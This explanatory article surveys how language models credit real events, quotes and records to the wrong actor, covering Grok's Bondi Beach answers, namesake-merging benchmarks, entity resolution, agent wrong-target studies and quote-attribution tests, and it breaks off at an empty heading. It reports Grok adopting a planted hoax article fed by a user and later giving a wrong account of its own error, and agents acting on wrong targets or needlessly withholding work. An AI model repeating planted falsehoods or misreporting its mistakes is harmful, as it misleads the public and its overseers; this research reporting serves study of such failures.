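# How language models credit real achievements, quotes and incidents to the wrong person, organisation or AI system

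## What does it mean for a model to credit a real deed to the wrong actor?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, can describe an event correctly but name the wrong person, company or AI system as responsible. Researchers usually count this as a form of hallucination, which Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes as "plausible yet nonfactual content". This error involves a real event, unlike the best-known hallucinations, such as invented court cases.

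### The Bondi Beach case

On Sunday 14 December 2025, a father and son opened fire on a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a bystander and shopkeeper originally from Syria, ran out from behind a parked car, tackled one of the gunmen and wrestled his gun away. Ahmed was shot in the arm and hand. According to the timeline in Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*, this happened at about 6:45 pm, footage reached the social network X about an hour later, and the television network 7News had named him by about 11 pm.

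A different name was already circulating. The Daily, a website styled as a news outlet, had published an article in which "Edward Crabtree", a 43-year-old IT professional, disarmed the attacker and then gave an interview from a hospital bed. Fact-checkers quickly debunked it. Schenk (2025), in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter*, found from the domain record that somebody had registered the site anonymously on the day of the attack. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reports that Marie-Laure Mathot of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF noticed that the photograph of the article's supposed author changed each time the page loaded. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, compared the story with the police statement and the video. In the article, the shooting begins at 2:47 pm on Saturday, but police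 say it began at 6:40 pm on Sunday. The article also describes Crabtree pinning the gunman to the ground until help comes, but in the video the gunman walks away.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when a user tags it. According to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025), the fake article was on X by 9:46 pm. At 12:20 am Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, posted that the story was AI-generated disinformation. Grok produced its first reply naming Crabtree as the hero five minutes later, more than an hour after a major broadcaster had published the right answer.

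Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, traced how Grok came to name Crabtree. Two users had taken offence at a viral post praising Ahmed. One told Grok to give the hero's real name, and Grok correctly named Ahmed. The other then supplied the contents of the fake article, and Grok changed its answer to Crabtree, adding details of a visit from the prime minister and a likely bravery medal.

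Grok corrected the error inconsistently. According to Startup Daily, it repeated Crabtree's name to several people for about an hour, then gave both names, then called the Crabtree story fake, but as late as 4 am it was still occasionally naming Crabtree as the hero. ARY News' *Grok falsely identifies hero of Bondi Beach shooting* quotes a later reply that attributed the mix-up to viral posts and possibly "a reporting error or a joke referencing a fictional character". That account of the origin was also wrong. When Information Age asked, Grok did point to the fake site. DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, confirmed Ahmed's name at a press conference. xAI answered press questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", and does not seem to have explained the error.

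### Actor, act and source

Misattribution means crediting or blaming the wrong party for something that really happened or was really said. The sentence "Edward Crabtree disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach, The Daily reported" contains an actor, an act and a source, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. Here the act is real and the actor is wrong. One post that DW examined described Crabtree as a 43-year-old father of two who owned a local fruit shop, repeating details that news outlets had published about Ahmed, who actually disarmed the gunman, and changing only the name.

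Fabrication means stating something that never happened. Grok's answers contained some of that as well (the pinned gunman, the prime minister's visit), and Crabtree himself is an invention, so the case mixes fabrication with misattribution. The AI Incident Database's *Grok AI Reportedly Generated Fabricated Civilian Hero Identity During Bondi Beach Shooting* describes a "fabricated" identity to which Grok "misattributed heroic actions". The two labels are compatible as long as each applies to a single claim and not to a whole answer. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of annotated Arabic chatbot answers, labels individual stretches of text because one answer may combine a wrong entity with a fabricated source.

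Omission is a different failure. "A bystander disarmed a gunman" is true and leaves Ahmed without credit, but it doesn't credit anyone else. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models can name a quotation's author, calls this "suppression".

Published classifications divide these errors differently, and their labels can mislead. *HAD* (2025) uses "fictional attribution" for a made-up quote or claim credited to a real person, which is closer to the opposite of misattribution. It puts confusion between individuals or events under errors of inference. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, lists "Entity", "False Concatenation" and "Attribution Failure" separately, and a merged biography could plausibly fit any of the three.

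Counts of misattribution depend on how it is defined. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) had annotators mark errors in the answers of three chatbots of that period. Wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors and invented statements 14.1%. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, sorted 1,497 errors that six newer chatbots made on questions about the day's news. They put only 67 of them, 4.5%, under "entity misbinding", meaning a fact attributed to the wrong person, organisation or location. The 48.3% and 4.5% are shares of errors, not rates of misattribution. The difference between them doesn't show a tenfold improvement, because the tasks differ and Suzgun and colleagues placed most errors under failures of search, including cases where a chatbot gave general knowledge in place of what a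 named speaker had said. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, note that scores on hallucination benchmarks are comparable only where the definitions, units and test material are close enough.

### The forms it takes

The error comes in several forms, which differ in how the right and the wrong actor are related.

- Two people share a name and the model writes one life for both. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name that belongs to a figure in American football and also to a swimmer. A paragraph about "Dick Hanley" can take facts from each.
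- A similar organisation or product gets the credit. Cossio cites Google's early chatbot Bard, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first images of a planet outside the solar system. Such images exist, but an older telescope took the first one.
- The right person appears in the wrong role. In the most damaging version, a journalist who reported on a crime comes out as the criminal. Suzgun and colleagues built a milder case into a test question about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe: the BBC had described who the nine victims were, and the question asked for the make-up of the group of six survivors. One of the wrong options was the description of the victims, word for word.
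- The words are real and the publisher or author is wrong. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to resemble them, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The Bondi hoax invited the same confusion, since its web address imitated that of a real Australian outlet, The Daily Aus.
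- A model misnames itself. Asked what it is, a chatbot from one developer gives the name of another developer's product, and whatever it goes on to do or get wrong may then go down against the other company.

### Where a name in an answer comes from

Developers train a language model by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The weights end up holding something like a dense set of associations between names, words and contexts, and training doesn't store facts as records with a field for who did what. For a famous deed, the associations are normally enough to produce the right name. A model's trained-in knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, and it ends at the date when the training text ends.

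To answer questions about events after its training data ends, a chatbot depends on retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually from the web, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. To measure how much retrieval matters, Suzgun and colleagues gave chatbots multiple-choice questions over fourteen days in February 2026, drawn from BBC stories of the same day. On the questions about the United States and Canada, the chatbots got 51–61% right with web search off and 89–97% with it on. Blind guessing would get 20%. When retrieval went wrong, the chatbot often found a page on the right subject with different details and answered accurately from that page. The researchers call these "smart wrong" answers.

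The Crabtree error is a retrieval error, if retrieval includes text that users supply. Grok's weights could not have contained anything about a shooting a few hours old, so both names must have come from its input. Information Age saw a user give Grok the article's contents, while The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) describes Grok citing the article. Grok probably found the page itself in some cases and got it from users in others, but without an account from xAI it is hard to say how often each happened. Planted pages are a wider problem for chatbots that search.

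An entity is the particular person, organisation, product or AI system that a name refers to. One entity can have several names, and several entities can share one. Newspapers spelled the Bondi bystander's name three ways: "Ahmed al Ahmed", "Ahmed Al Ahmed" and "Ahmed al-Ahmed". "Naveed Akram" was the name of both an alleged gunman and an unconnected man living in New South Wales. A system conflates two entities when it treats them as one and so joins facts about both under a single name. The Dick Hanley paragraph does this. The Crabtree answer instead replaced Ahmed's name with a false one, since there was no second man to confuse him with.

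### Why a search for the deed does not expose it

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often look up the event. This tends to expose a fabricated event, because there is little or nothing to find, but it can miss a misattribution, because the event is real. For example, a search for the bystander who disarmed a Bondi gunman brings up the video, the politicians' praise and the injuries, and everything except the name matches what Grok wrote. A reader who has confirmed the act can easily conclude that the whole sentence is correct.

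A fact-checker needs to check the pairing of actor and act. Schenk did this by searching Google News for "Edward Crabtree" together with "Bondi". The results were fact checks, stories that mentioned Ahmed, and one report about Grok's mistake. Crabtree was an easy case because he existed only in the hoax. A wrong actor who is a real person is harder to catch. After the attack, social media users, not a chatbot, spread a Facebook photograph of an innocent man who shared the gunman's name, Naveed Akram, as a picture of the gunman. The Sydney Morning Herald reports that CBS News picked up the claim. The name was right, the man was real and the crime had happened, so it took a further fact to tell the two men apart. DW pointed out that the surviving gunman lay critically injured in hospital while his namesake was posting a video to protest his innocence.

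Automatic checking can share the weakness. A common method splits a long answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and looks each one up. FActScore, a widely used metric of this type that *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* examines, gives an answer $y$ the share of its atomic facts $A_y$ that a reference source $C$ supports:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

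Suppose a paragraph on Dick Hanley contains four facts about the football man and four about the swimmer of the same name. The paragraph can score 8/8 because each fact is supported by an article about a Dick Hanley, even though no one man fits all eight. The metric scores each fact separately and doesn't check whether they all concern the same person.

The splitting step can also remove the error before the lookup begins. Belikova and Rykov note that claim-level scores depend on how a system splits the text and how much context each piece keeps. If the system reduces Grok's reply to "a man disarmed the gunman", a good reference source will support the claim, even though the same source would contradict "Edward Crabtree disarmed the gunman".

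Chatbots do not reliably notice a wrong actor, even with web access. Suzgun and colleagues wrote questions about real news stories with one detail altered, which could be the actor, the timing or something invented. In one story, the BBC credited the Center for Progressive Reform with an estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question credited the estimate to the Heritage Foundation and offered 53% among the answers, so a chatbot that matched the number and ignored the name would pick it. Each model answered 100 such questions. Gemini 3 Pro did best, accepting the false premise 20% of the time, while GPT-5 accepted it 64% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, and the figures combine wrong actors with the other alterations, so they don't show how often the models accepted a swapped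 name.

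## How often do models merge people or organisations that share a name?

In 2024, researchers gave models passages about several namesakes, and about a fifth of the answers merged them. Nobody seems to have published the same count for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from related tasks, such as deciding whether a record belongs to a given company or choosing which of several contacts named Alex to email. Researchers deliberately chose easily confused cases for these tests, so the results don't give the rate in ordinary use.

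### Biographies written from several people's pages

The Dick Hanley paragraph comes from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, by Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee of National Taiwan University. The paragraph combines two men of that name, giving the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football coach's death year, 1970.

Chiang and Lee tested how easily models produce such paragraphs by drawing 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, software retrieved the five best-matching 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model had to write a biography from those passages alone, with citations. The passages kept their article titles, including labels such as "(Swimmer)", so the model often had a clue for telling the namesakes apart. But in the prompt, Chiang and Lee asked for a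 biography of "the person" and included two sample answers that each described a single individual, which probably made models more likely to write one life story. A model could still have done well by choosing one namesake and ignoring the rest.

Chiang and Lee sorted texts into three categories by comparing how many real people each text's facts came from with how many people a reader with no outside knowledge would think it described.

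- One biography, one person: the model picked a namesake and stuck to him.
- One biography, several people: this is the merged case. One model began with John Hemming, the British explorer born in 1935, and then gave him a physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford, that belongs to a different John Hemming.
- Several biographies, several people: the text keeps the namesakes apart. One answer described Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Latter-day Saints, and then Joseph F. Smith, a congressman from Pennsylvania.

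### Tying each fact to one person

The Hemming biography scores 100% on FActScore, which checks atomic facts one at a time, because every fact in it is true of some John Hemming and any article can count as support. Chiang and Lee's replacement, D-FActScore (Disambig-FActScore), adds two steps between splitting the text into facts and checking them. An annotator first groups the facts by the person they appear to describe, based only on the text's wording, and then links each group to one real person. The annotator checks each group only against that person's article.

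In symbols, let $A_y$ be the atomic facts in a text $y$, split into groups $A_{y,1}, \dots, A_{y,N}$. In the automated version of the metric, the person linked to group $i$ is the one whose article supports most of it:

$$e_i^* = \arg\max_{e} \; \big(\text{number of facts in } A_{y,i} \text{ that the article on } e \text{ supports}\big)$$

The score is the share of all facts that survive this stricter check:

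$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\text{number of facts in } A_{y,i} \text{ that the article on } e_i^* \text{ supports}\big)$$

Suppose a model writes a paragraph of five facts about "John Stewart", but three are true of a Northern Irish politician and two of a folk singer with the same name.

| Fact in the paragraph | Does any John Stewart's article support it? | Does the politician's article support it? |
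|---|---|---|
| Born in 1983 | Yes | Yes |
| Has represented East Antrim since 2017 | Yes | Yes |
| Has a degree from Cardiff University | Yes | Yes |
| Sang in a folk group | Yes | No |
| Released solo albums | Yes | No |

The paragraph scores 5/5 (100%) on FActScore. D-FActScore puts all five facts in one group because nothing in the paragraph indicates a second man. The politician's article supports three of the facts and the singer's supports two, so D-FActScore assigns the group to the politician and the score is 3/5 (60%). If the model had written "another John Stewart, a folk singer" before the last two facts, there would be two groups, each fully supported by the right man's article, and D-FActScore would rise to 5/5.

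D-FActScore is still fairly lenient, because it counts the facts about whichever person a merged biography covers most. If all the facts are true and they come from two people, the score can't fall below 50%.

Chiang and Lee hired three freelance fact-checkers to rate 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models. A biography contained about 21 atomic facts.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | Apparent people per text | Real people per text |
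|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 13B nearly always wrote what appeared to be a biography of one person, but it used facts from 1.7 people on average. It scored higher than Tulu on FActScore and lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama's tendency to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each sentence accurate, while Tulu copied less and separated people better. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person whose facts it used.

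In their summary, Chiang and Lee put the gap between the two scores at over 10% for four open models, but in their detailed results only Llama 2 13B exceeds ten points. They also ran an automated version of the metric on all 500 names with their standard prompt, and the gaps ranged from 1.5 points for ChatGPT to 8.6 for Llama 2 13B. The automated version is more lenient, with the Llama biographies in the table scoring 86.4 on it and 78.4 with human raters. The human ratings are probably the better evidence, though they cover only three models.

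The gap is a share of facts, not of biographies, and merging may not explain all of it. For example, a true statement about the right man that appears only in an article on his political party would count as correct under FActScore but not under D-FActScore. Some of ChatGPT's gap could come from such cases. But if merging does explain Llama's gap, merged biographies must have been common. A biography that mixes two people can lose at most half its score, so for the average loss to be 16.4 points, about a third or more of the biographies would have to mix two people.

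Llama 2 70B scored 86.4 on the automated metric, barely above the 13B version's 86.0. When the passages covered several people but a model wrote about just one, it chose the most famous, measured by Wikipedia page views, only 45–55% of the time.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Biographies take a lot of work to score. Two other teams in 2024 asked short questions instead, with reference answers to compare against.

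*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) also started from disambiguation pages. Among the articles listed under one name, Lee and colleagues looked for two passages about different entities that shared a sequence of four to nine words, a sign that the passages covered similar topics. GPT-4 wrote the first questions, which the two passages answer differently, and a smaller model trained on GPT-4's output wrote the rest. The researchers then searched the remaining articles for more answers. The resulting dataset has 36,098 questions about 102,624 entities, including organisations, places and albums as well as people. A sample question in the prompt asks for the age range of the Young Conservatives, which is 15 to 35 for the Czech organisation and 25 and under for the British one. Lee and colleagues checked 100 items by hand and found wrong reference answers in 4% of them.

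A good answer names every entity the passages cover and answers the question separately for each. Models fall short of this on questions such as "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" A good answer would say that Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from December 1929 to December 1930.

- GPT-4 named both men with their own dates, a complete answer.
- Mistral 7B named Felix, gave his dates and left out Joseph, a partial answer.
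- GPT-3.5 gave Felix's dates for "Senator Grundy" and didn't indicate which senator it meant, an ambiguous answer.
- Llama 2 7B gave a single Senator Grundy both terms, so that he served in 1929–30 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. This is a merged answer.

In the fifth category, the model gives no answer. Lee and colleagues sorted the answers with a program that looks for each reference answer and each full name. Its labels agreed with a human's about as well as two humans agreed with each other. The percentages below are for prompts that contained only relevant passages and no sample answers.

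| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39 | 25 | 12 | 21 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 42 | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 32 | 15 | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 | 34 | 23 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7 | 47 | 19 | 20 | 7 |

The share of complete answers varied more than fivefold across models, while the share that merged namesakes stayed between 19% and 23%. GPT-4 gave complete answers most often but merged namesakes about as often as the rest. Adding two sample answers to the prompt cut GPT-4's share of merged answers to 13% and hardly changed the other models' shares. When the models saw only one relevant passage, they usually found the answer in it, so the difficulty came from seeing several namesakes at once.

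The sorting program cannot detect misattributions in which a model swaps two people's details. If a model gave Felix Joseph's dates and Joseph Felix's dates, the program would count the answer as complete because both names and both sets of dates would be present. Lee and colleagues noticed this and found no such swap in 600 answers they read.

*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related test called WhoQA, built from Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. The researchers grouped entries with the same name and used a template to write a question about a property the entries all have, such as occupation or date of birth. For example, "What is George Washington's occupation?" comes with passages about a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Two annotators checked the passages and discarded faulty questions. The remaining 5,152 questions have 3.25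 different answers on average and at most eight.

The eleven models tested were 92–98% accurate when given one passage at a time. When given the passages about all the namesakes together, with no warning that they conflicted, accuracy ranged from 10% for Qwen1.5 14B to 84% for Llama 3 70B. A prompt that warned of the conflict and gave examples improved accuracy for most models, including GPT-3.5, which rose from 36% to 59%.

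WhoQA mostly measures whether an answer leaves out namesakes, so these drops are not merge rates. Pham and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained every answer that the passages supported. A response that merged three men into one George Washington who was a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist would count as correct, while a sensible request for clarification would count as wrong. They also read up to 100 responses per model to questions on which the model had given none of the correct answers. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer in 99% of them, often pointing out that several people had the name, while Qwen1.5 72B had declined in only 8% and often picked one person without comment.

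### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have rerun D-FActScore or the five-way count from *AmbigDocs* on models released in 2025 or 2026. Two teams have tested newer models on the AmbigDocs questions, but they used other measures.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, gave 1,000 of the questions to three models from late in the GPT-4 era. To pass, a response had to include every right answer and no wrong one. With all the passages in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed on 54% of questions, GPT-4o-mini on 52% and Qwen2.5 72B on 41%. All three figures are higher than GPT-4's 39%, but Wang and colleagues didn't require the model to attach each answer to the right full name, so a list that merged the namesakes could pass.

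Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when one namesake has more coverage. They kept one passage for one entity and raised the number for the other from one to three. Llama 3.3's score fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model favouring the better-documented answer and omitting the other. Real search results are often similarly uneven, so models may tend to leave out a little-known person who shares a name with a famous one.

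*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the most capable general chatbots in this line of work. It ran GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open models on 1,000 AmbigDocs items and measured how evenly each answer drew on the passages. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 100 (everything from one passage), the three closed models scored between 20.5 and 26.1, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.5. All seven models favoured the first passage, which accounted for 69% of the answer for Llama 3.1 8B.

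Yang and colleagues also split each answer into claims and checked whether the supplied passages supported them. The three closed models scored 82–92%. This check has the same gap as FActScore, because the passages would support both of Senator Grundy's terms, a century apart. A merged answer could also score well on evenness, since it uses everybody's passage. The results show that newer models still handle namesakes unevenly, but they don't measure how often models merge them.

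*Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this more directly for organisations, using recent models. It studies entity resolution, which means deciding which records in a database refer to the same entity. In public procurement, this determines which supplier gets the credit for a contract. The team used French supplier records, in which an official company number, hidden from the model, gives the right answer. They showed a model between one and sixteen verified records of a company, each with a name, city and postcode, and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. Some new records did, and others came from a different company with a similar name.

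When shown one verified record, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of similarly named companies that weren't true matches. With sixteen records, it accepted 24.5%. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate rose from 0% to 22%, and the rates for six open models rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. The Claude models made few of these errors with one record because they rejected nearly everything, including most true matches. Sonnet 5 accepted only 11% of the true matches and Haiku 5.5 accepted none. With sixteen records, they accepted 71% and 53%, so they had become somewhat better at telling companies apart but also much more likely to answer yes.

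The change seems to come from the variety of the records. Each new record adds a town, a legal form or a word in the name that an outsider might happen to share. Prompt length doesn't explain the change, because when Han and colleagues repeated one record sixteen times, false matches fell in five of the six open models and rose by about a point in the sixth.

Models were also more likely to accept a wrong record when the profile already contained one. The team replaced one of the four genuine records in a profile with a record from the outsider, then offered a second record from the same outsider. Haiku 5.5's acceptance rate rose from 7.5% to 14.2%, and Sonnet 5's, with reasoning switched on, rose from 13.2% to 24.5%. If this carries over to other settings, once a person's profile contains one fact about a namesake, models would be more likely to add others.

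Adding records to a company's profile did no such damage in the Czech and Bulgarian data, where one entry with a full address is usually enough to identify the company. Even there, the six open models wrongly matched 42–57% of the most similarly named outsiders when given a single record. The French companies in the test were also larger than most, with at least seventeen records each.

### Agents that choose the right tool and the wrong target

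A merged biography misinforms its reader. When a model can also send messages or delete files, confusing two names has more immediate consequences. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested agents, meaning models that act through software tools, on exactly this. They count an entity binding failure when the agent picks the correct tool $t^*$ but applies it to an entity $\hat{e}$ other than the intended one $e^*$:

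$$t = t^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{e} \neq e^*$$

An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" might correctly choose the email tool and write to the wrong Alex.

The test had 60 tasks in simulated email, calendar, document, customer-record and issue-tracking systems. Five models (two Amazon Nova models, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) tried each task under six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four methods required the agent to act. Of these, one gave the agent the whole situation, two narrowed the list of tools first, and one retrieved candidate entities. The other two added a check on the entity and let the agent hold back or ask.

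The agents never used the wrong tool, but under the four methods that required action, they acted on the wrong target in 24–26% of runs. Narrowing the tools or listing the candidates made almost no difference.

Only a small part of that 26% involves people or things with the same name. Each method had 300 runs, and the plain method failed in 78 of them. The published breakdown implies that 25 of those failures came from five tasks with no identifiable target, such as deleting "the old launch plan" when there were several. Suresh Babu and Indukuri counted any action on those tasks as wrong, so an agent that couldn't ask for clarification was bound to fail. Without those tasks, the failure rate is 53 in 275, or about 19%. Another 40 failures came from calendar tasks that depended on timing, where the agents typically moved an internal launch meeting instead of the launch event. The remaining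 13 came from name collisions and from projects whose names appeared in several systems. The rate for name collisions was 20% under all four methods, which suggests the same few cases failed each time, though the figure is rough because there were so few tasks.

Customer service agents face a related problem, since they may have to notice that a customer's details don't belong together. *KC-Bench* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop on customers whose stated name and email address conflicted with the shop's records. The agents missed mismatches such as a "lee jack" with the email address of a "SimMaria" about as often as they missed subtler ones. An agent that proceeds despite a mismatch can disclose one customer's address and order history to another.

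Entity checks stopped the wrong-target actions in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's test completely. In principle, the check gives each candidate $e$ for a mention $m$ a score $s(m,e)$ between 0 and 1 and lets the agent act only if the best candidate $\hat{e}$ is both good enough and clearly ahead of the runner-up $e_2$:

$$s(m,\hat{e}) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s(m,\hat{e}) - s(m,e_2) > \delta$$

With $\tau = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, scores of 0.80 for Alex Chen and 0.75 for Alex Kumar would block the email, because the gap between them is smaller than $\delta$. In the experiment, the models followed written instructions to compare candidates rather than using a separately calibrated score. The stricter of the two methods also made the agent record its evidence for each choice.

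Wrong-target actions fell to 0% with both checks, but task success fell from about 74% to 32% with the basic check and 26% with the stricter one. Most of that loss was unnecessary. In 300 runs with the basic check, the agents completed 95 tasks, rightly held back in the 25 runs with no identifiable target, and held back in the other 180 even though the task had a right answer. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the agents never asked needlessly, but they measured this only on tasks with a single plausible candidate.

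An agent that never acts would also score 0% on wrong targets, so the zero has to be weighed against the 180 missed tasks. The comparison is also uneven, because the four ordinary methods didn't allow questions. An agent that asks only when it is unsure might avoid many of the 78 errors while missing far fewer tasks, but this experiment didn't include one.

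## How often do models credit quotes, discoveries and articles to the wrong source?

In a 2026 test without web search, GPT-5.1 credited about 60% of quotations to the wrong person. Some tests of news chatbots have had similar error rates, but those rates usually also count dead links, missing sources and invented quotes. The rate for misattribution alone is lower, and the published results often don't list it separately.

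### Quotations from equally famous authors

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, by Eliza Berman and colleagues at New York University, introduced AttriBench, a set of short quotations whose authors a model has to name. The team wanted to know whether models credit some groups of authors more reliably than others. Comparing the groups directly would be misleading, because models do better with famous authors, who are disproportionately White men in quotation collections. In the team's starting corpus of 500,000 quotes, 82% of the authors were White and 64% were men. White men typically had about three times as many Google results for their names as Black women.

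Berman and colleagues therefore matched authors on fame. They defined an author's fame $h$ as the base-10 logarithm of the number of Google results for the name, so a score of 5 means 100,000 results. Black women were the smallest group. For each Black woman $r$, a program looked for a Black man, a White woman and a White man with similar scores, and kept the set of four if the squared differences were small enough:

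$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} (h_j - h_r)^2 < 3$$

This limit is loose and lets each of the three differ from her by nearly a factor of ten. To keep the groups similar, a running correction favoured a higher match when a group had drifted too low and a lower one when it had drifted too high. The team ran the program 100 times in different random orders and kept the best result. There, the groups' average scores differ by less than 0.002, and matched authors typically differ by a factor of two in search results. Each author in a set of four contributes the same number of quotes.

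The resulting dataset has 7,964 quotes by 2,968 authors. A second dataset of 7,656 quotes balances Black, White, Asian and Latino authors in the same way, but without regard to gender.

Eleven models answered two questions about each quote, three times each. The direct question asked the model to identify the author. The indirect question asked for a brief summary of the context in which the quote was written, so the model could choose whether to mention the author. GPT-5.1 did best on the direct question, with 26.7% of its answers correct on the first dataset, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet got about 25%. Both scored a few points lower on the second dataset. At least six models stayed below 10%.

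### Wrong names and missing names

An accuracy of 26.7% doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 misattributed the other 73.3%, because some answers named nobody. Berman and colleagues report how often this happened for each group in an appendix. Since the groups are the same size, averaging them gives the overall rate, and subtraction gives the rate of wrong names:

$$P(\text{wrong name}) = 1 - P(\text{right name}) - P(\text{no name})$$

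For GPT-5.1 on the direct question, this is 100 − 26.7 − 13.0, or 60.3%. The table shows the same calculation on the first dataset for the models whose exact accuracy the paper gives.

| Model | Question | Right author (%) | Wrong author (%) | No author (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 26.7 | 60.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect | 13.0 | 29.2 | 57.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Direct | 22.5 | 66.5 | 11.0 |
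| Kimi-K2.5 | Indirect | 16.4 | 49.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Direct | 1.7 | 72.8 | 25.5 |

Most failures on the direct question were therefore misattributions. The models sometimes said that they didn't know, but they usually gave a name.

The indirect question roughly halved the rates at which GPT-5.1 gave both wrong and right names. When GPT-5.1 named somebody, it was right 31% of the time under both questions, and Kimi-K2.5 was right 25% of the time under both. If the models had been leaving out the names they were least sure of, the remaining names should have been more accurate. Omission therefore seems to have had little to do with caution, at least for these two models.

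These rates are probably much higher than a typical user would see. The matching procedure deliberately includes authors about whom few models have learned much, and accuracy rose steadily with an author's fame. The models also had no web search. Berman and colleagues switched off reasoning, the working-out that many models produce before they answer, in every model that had it except GPT-OSS-120B, which ran on its lowest setting. A model that reasons might recall more authors, or decline to answer instead of guessing. The experiment didn't measure either effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then.

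The answer key is another possible source of error. It comes from a corpus that other researchers had used for matching quotes to images, and quotations often circulate online under the wrong name. The team dropped any quote that the corpus listed under more than one author, then checked 200 of the remaining quotes by hand and found two wrong attributions. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.5%. The team doesn't say what they checked the quotes against, and if they relied on quotation sites, they could have missed a misattribution that every site repeats. A model would then be marked wrong for naming the real author and right for repeating the popular mistake. Still, errors in the key would have to be far more common than this to explain a 60% error rate.

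### When the author's name is in the prompt

Berman and colleagues also repeated the test with five attributed quotes in the prompt, including the one they were asking about. The models then answered the direct question with nearly perfect accuracy, so they could copy a name when asked for one.

The indirect question gave more varied results. The team measures omission in two ways. Let $a(q)$ be the true author of a quote $q$ and $M(q)$ the set of authors named in the answer:

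$$S_{\text{omit}} = P\big(M(q) = \emptyset\big) \quad \text{with no evidence in the prompt}$$

$$S_{\text{evid}} = P\big(a(q) \notin M(q)\big) \quad \text{with the author in the prompt}$$

$S_{\text{omit}}$ counts only answers without a name, while $S_{\text{evid}}$ also counts answers with a wrong name.

Without evidence in the prompt, the share of answers that named no author ranged from 34% for Kimi-K2.5 to 77% for GPT-OSS-120B. When the prompt contained five quotes with labelled authors, including the right one, GLM-5 failed to give the right name about 1% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 4%, but Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B failed about 21% of the time. The failure rate could well be higher with ordinary web pages, because real search results are rarely this clean.

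The team is concerned that models leave out some people more than others. In one example, GPT-5.1 identified Alice Walker as the author of a quote when asked directly, but left her out of its answer to the indirect question, while naming an author of similar fame. The team doesn't claim that a model should name the author in a one-sentence summary of a quote's context, and it isn't obvious that it should. When they added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the question, every model was close to perfect with the evidence in the prompt.

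### Gaps by race and gender

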